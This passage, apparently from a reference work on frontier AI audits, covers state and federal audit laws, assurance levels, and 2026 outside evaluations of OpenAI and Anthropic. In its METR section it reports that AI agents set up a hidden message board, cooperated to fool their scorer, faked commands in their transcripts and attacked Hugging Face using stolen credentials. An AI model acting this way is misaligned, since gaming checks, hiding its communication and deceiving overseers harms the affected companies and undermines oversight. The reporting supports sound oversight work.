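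If Congress passed the federal bill, Illinois might let developers follow it instead of the state's own law. Illinois can accept a federal substitute only if the substitute's requirements for outside audits of catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting are at least broadly equivalent to its own. The White House's voluntary review of new models would therefore not be enough.

### Too few auditors

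Latham & Watkins expects that developers will at first have few auditors to choose from under the Illinois requirements. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the industry. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors might learn AI safety in time for 2028.

One reply is that there won't be many companies to audit. A supporter of the federal bill, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it covers only a "handful of companies". A few good teams could examine all of them, and a firm legal date gives accountants and researchers a reason to form such teams now. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before audits become mandatory, to give auditors some practice.

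A small market makes auditors more dependent on their clients. An audit firm whose only clients are three frontier developers could lose about a third of its income if one of them took offense at an audit and left.

### No agreed standards

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry "premature" at a hearing on AB 1405 because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and warned that it would cause distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the committee that businesses wouldn't work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

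The comparison with accounting only partly answers the Chamber's objection. Accountants check a company's figures against detailed rules that took decades to develop. Under AB 1405, auditors are to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that they sometimes aren't.

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so she can do useful work before experts agree on how dangerous a model may be. The federal verifier would need a standard for acceptable risk, and the bill's weighing of benefits against disasters is too loose to serve as one. The public cares more about whether the risk is acceptable than about whether a company followed its framework. Still, it would make sense to begin with compliance audits, which auditors can do without that standard, and publish their methods so that verifiers could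 build on them.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under all these schemes, the audited company pays the auditor. Financial audits work the same way, and their history supports arguments for and against this arrangement. Investors rely on audited accounts every day, but Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while also earning large consulting fees from the company.

The Illinois and California rules against fees that depend on the result don't stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year. The EU has more detailed rules on auditor independence for online platforms. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. A platform can't hire an auditor that has sold it other services related to the audited matters in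 the previous 12 months, and the auditor must agree not to sell it any such services for 12 months afterwards. An auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

The European auditors have a right to enter the platform's premises and get answers to their questions. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform must publish what it will do about the recommendations, or why it won't follow them. Illinois doesn't require such a response, so a developer there could publish the same criticism two years in a row without an explanation. The EU auditors must also look beyond paperwork and judge whether platforms have reduced serious risks effectively, as the Digital Services Act requires.

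The FRONTIER Act addresses the same conflict of interest differently. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard for acceptable risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier with several clients would then have more to lose from approving a dangerous model than from offending one client. But officials might learn that a verifier was too lenient only after a disaster, which weakens the threat.

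## Outside assessments of frontier AI companies, 2025–2026

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outsiders will mostly need a frontier AI company's invitation to examine it in depth. The two sides negotiate how long the evaluators stay, what they see and what they may publish. Some evaluators got much more access in 2026. One team read the reasoning of AI agents that had attacked another company, and another worked from Anthropic's offices.

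### Assessment by invitation

Brundage and colleagues described the usual practice at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had only the access that any customer has, and a few could test a model before its release, usually through queries alone. They worked under confidential contracts, and the company could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An assessment normally covered one model at one moment, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without having them reassessed. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers couldn't contact them about the tests.

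Companies say they invite evaluators because they can't publish everything themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to see what it keeps confidential and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. The industry has also begun to write common rules through the Frontier Model Forum, a body for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues welcome the Forum's first best practices but consider standards in this field immature.

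Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

A company can also stop giving an evaluator access to its models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute could not require either company to provide access.

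### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in her conclusion, not how safe the company is. A high level could therefore accompany a finding that the company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with and without some safeguards; a few internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
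| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; test logs, full safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas she didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
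| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates. The access at AAL-1 also includes word probabilities, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box.

Suppose a company says that its new model passed a test for help with biological weapons and that a committee then approved the release. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests on the model and read the company's description of how the committee works. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the committee's records, interview people who took part, and check that customers are using the model the auditors examined. At AAL-3, they have enough information about the company's computing power to notice if it secretly trained a second, more dangerous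 model. At AAL-4, they also make sure nobody has faked that information. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this highest level to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 next for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being.

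From AAL-2 upwards, auditors increasingly examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the others. An auditor who examines only a company's best-known chatbot may find that its safeguards work well and never learn about an internal model with weaker ones. The attack on Hugging Face six months later showed the risk of overlooking internal models, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

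### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders study those agents' behaviour soon after the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work.

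The investigation covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?
4. What happened, and in what order?
5. How did the agents work together?
6. What reasoning led them to attack?
7. Did they try to hide what they were doing?

The assessment did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, or a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's infrastructure. The outside researchers could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

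For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search was likely to miss agents that helped plan the attack but did not take part in it. After the researchers reported that their data might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main communication channel. The two sets overlapped, so the total was about 1,300. To find out how much was still missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that channel.

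### What the investigators found

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, which made the task impossible for many agents.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared the sandbox's package service, where an agent could see traces of what others had requested. One agent began leaving messages there by writing them as folder names. About 1,200 agents found this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

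Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But according to their written reasoning, they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore divided up the search for ways to fool the scorer. Some looked for ways to replace the target program with one they could break into, and others tried to alter their own transcripts.

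The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, and about 700 agents joined it. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, whereas in an earlier account in KQED, they were trying to get the test answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer never ran the check the agents were trying to evade, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

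The investigators also found faked commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts. In these, an agent ran one command but made the record show another. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting its log afterwards, but they could not rule this out because a perfect forgery would leave no trace.

### How far to trust the findings

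The account of what the agents did is fairly strong, because the researchers could compare the messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. The explanation of why the agents did it is weaker, because the researchers could not query the unreleased model that about 95% of them ran on. OpenAI had shut down and restricted that model after the incident. With access, the researchers could have tested whether the model still cheated when it had a solvable task or no message board.

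One possible cause was also out of scope. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers. To judge whether the same thing could happen again, an outsider needs to know how much that training contributed.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents review most of them. These reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second reviewer suggested that the first had been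 too harsh because other agents had approved the submission.

METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators don't have this worry, because the law gives them access without the airline's consent.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public version. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

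| Question | What the public report gives | What an assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, both in an internal test | A precise version of the unreleased model, and where else OpenAI used it |
| 2. Purpose and people | A research model that OpenAI did not intend for production | Whether it helps to train models that the public uses, and whom the attack affected |
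| 3. Data | The kind of task and the main instructions | The training data, and what the agents learned about working together |
| 4. Performance | How many agents joined the message board and the attack | How often agents behave this way in ordinary work |
| 5. Failures | A detailed reconstruction of one incident | Earlier and later incidents, and whether OpenAI's fixes work |
| 6. Outside checks | The investigators' names, access, methods and terms | The transcripts, and a way to test the unreleased model |

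The answer on failures is the most detailed of the six. The Dutch and New York disclosures contain nothing comparable on system failures.

Brundage and colleagues wrote before this investigation, so its rating here, AAL-1, is this reference's own judgement. Incident records and unedited reasoning are richer evidence than an AAL-1 auditor might expect. But six days is short even for that level, and the investigators relied on OpenAI to tell them how it had collected the data. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its own investigation, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

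### What Anthropic's public report left out

METR has also reviewed companies' own risk assessments. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for the review. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at AAL-1.

A year later, METR reviewed part of a newer report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. The report argues that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across many situations, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the misalignment it knows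 about.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less confidence in the safeguards and in the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

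The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement. An argument that depends on the limits of Anthropic's models doesn't show that the safeguards are good, and it will stop working as the models become more capable. An argument that depends on good safeguards might still hold.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

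Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. The review shows how an outsider can partly make up for the omission without publishing the examples, by telling readers in which direction the examples would change their opinion.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions but not whether the evidence was accurate. In this reference's judgement, the review is at the low end of AAL-1, since an auditor at that level would normally also test the model.

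### The case for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for closer assessment by embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a period with access to staff and internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this in an essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators called AI Evaluator Forum, also links to statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then made a related pledge to the government to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

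According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees directly. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety promises and look for problems its own staff have overlooked. Most other outside evaluators get access to a model when it is almost finished, and see only the tests and documents that the company has prepared for them.

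The open letter, published on 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. It sets five minimum conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier companies don't own or govern them and have no other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
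- **Different viewpoints.** Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a limited time.
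- **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish evaluators for unflattering findings, for example through lawsuits, and their funding doesn't disappear when they reach one.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and others.

Several signatories lead evaluation organisations, so they would benefit if every frontier company had to invite them in. But the conditions would also require them to reveal their methods and turn down other business with the companies they examine.

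Access alone doesn't make an evaluation good. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator with an employee's laptop could read documents for a month and still not know which test would reveal a hidden fault. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained had full access to a model's hidden layers but were still unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

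### Accenture's conflict of interest

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would be embedded at Anthropic. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

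The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. If its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues use and perhaps recommend to clients.

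Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The open letter proposed answers to both questions the same day.

There are arguments for choosing Accenture. It knows how large organisations use AI, so it may notice risks that a research group would miss, such as an agent with too much access to a client's files. It can also better afford to lose a client than a small evaluation firm can. Stricter rules on ownership and business ties might exclude most firms large enough to do the work quickly.

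Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor at AAL-3. Accenture could therefore not reach that level under the present terms, in which the audited company pays it, even with access to every model and document. METR already meets this requirement because it doesn't take payment from companies for its assessments.

### The dispute over publication

Evaluators who work inside a company learn more of its secrets, so the company has more reason to control what they write. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned that the findings might reveal trade secrets.

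Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) pointed out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes reported that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Both statements are correct, so the evaluators may be able to publish a conclusion but not the reasons for it.

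The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

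The redactions have a better justification than avoiding embarrassment. A rival that learned exactly how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could copy the methods, which people who worry that AI is developing too fast would not want either. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public can't tell whether another expert would have reached a different conclusion from it.

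METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and the terms allowed it to say whether its findings depended significantly on anything redacted. Readers can therefore see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. Most redactions in system cards and public registers come with much less explanation, or none.

In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold by then. METR was thus free to publish a less reassuring view than Anthropic might have liked.

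Here is how the terms of METR's work in 2026 compare. The levels are this reference's own placement.

| | August, OpenAI | October, Anthropic | November, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The Hugging Face incident | Risk from misaligned models | AI's effect on the speed of research |
| Evidence | Messages, about 1,300 transcripts and interviews with nine researchers | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other private data |
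| Company's control | Could redact non-public information | Could redact any part or block the whole review | Could redact non-public information |
| What the company removed | Some quotations, figures and details of the unreleased model | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Level | AAL-1 | Low end of AAL-1 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |

The company with the right to block publication of the October review removed nothing from it, probably because the review contained few secrets. The evaluators with the deepest access had most of their best evidence removed. An evaluator who has read only one report has less confidential information to reveal than one who has spent weeks with internal data. The right to block a review can still affect it if the evaluators soften a criticism before the company asks them to.

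The November work falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR had the kind of internal information an AAL-2 auditor would have, but it published only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. If the arrangement continues and METR can follow several models from training to release, later assessments could reach AAL-2.

Anthropic can redact any non-public information, while the open letter would allow companies to redact only for critical interests. Trade secrets would probably still qualify, so much of what Anthropic removed in November might have stayed secret under the letter's terms too.

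### Trust in the evaluators

When the evidence is secret, the public has to rely on the evaluators' judgement, and not everyone trusts them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluation organisations for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

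An evaluator's beliefs could influence which risks she looks for and how she interprets ambiguous evidence. Financial interests could bias her in the opposite direction. The letter's second condition seems the best response to both influences, because evaluators with different views are less likely to make the same mistakes. If METR and Accenture examined the same evidence and agreed, a sceptic would have more reason to believe them than either alone. But this only works if the company lets both see the evidence and publish their disagreements.

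OpenAI signed agreements with its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. They include METR, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He objects that they won't have the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September.

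OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The Accord asks for partnerships with independent evaluators, which are much easier to provide than the same access an employee has. He hopes the first phase will lead to that broader access, but OpenAI can decide whether it does.
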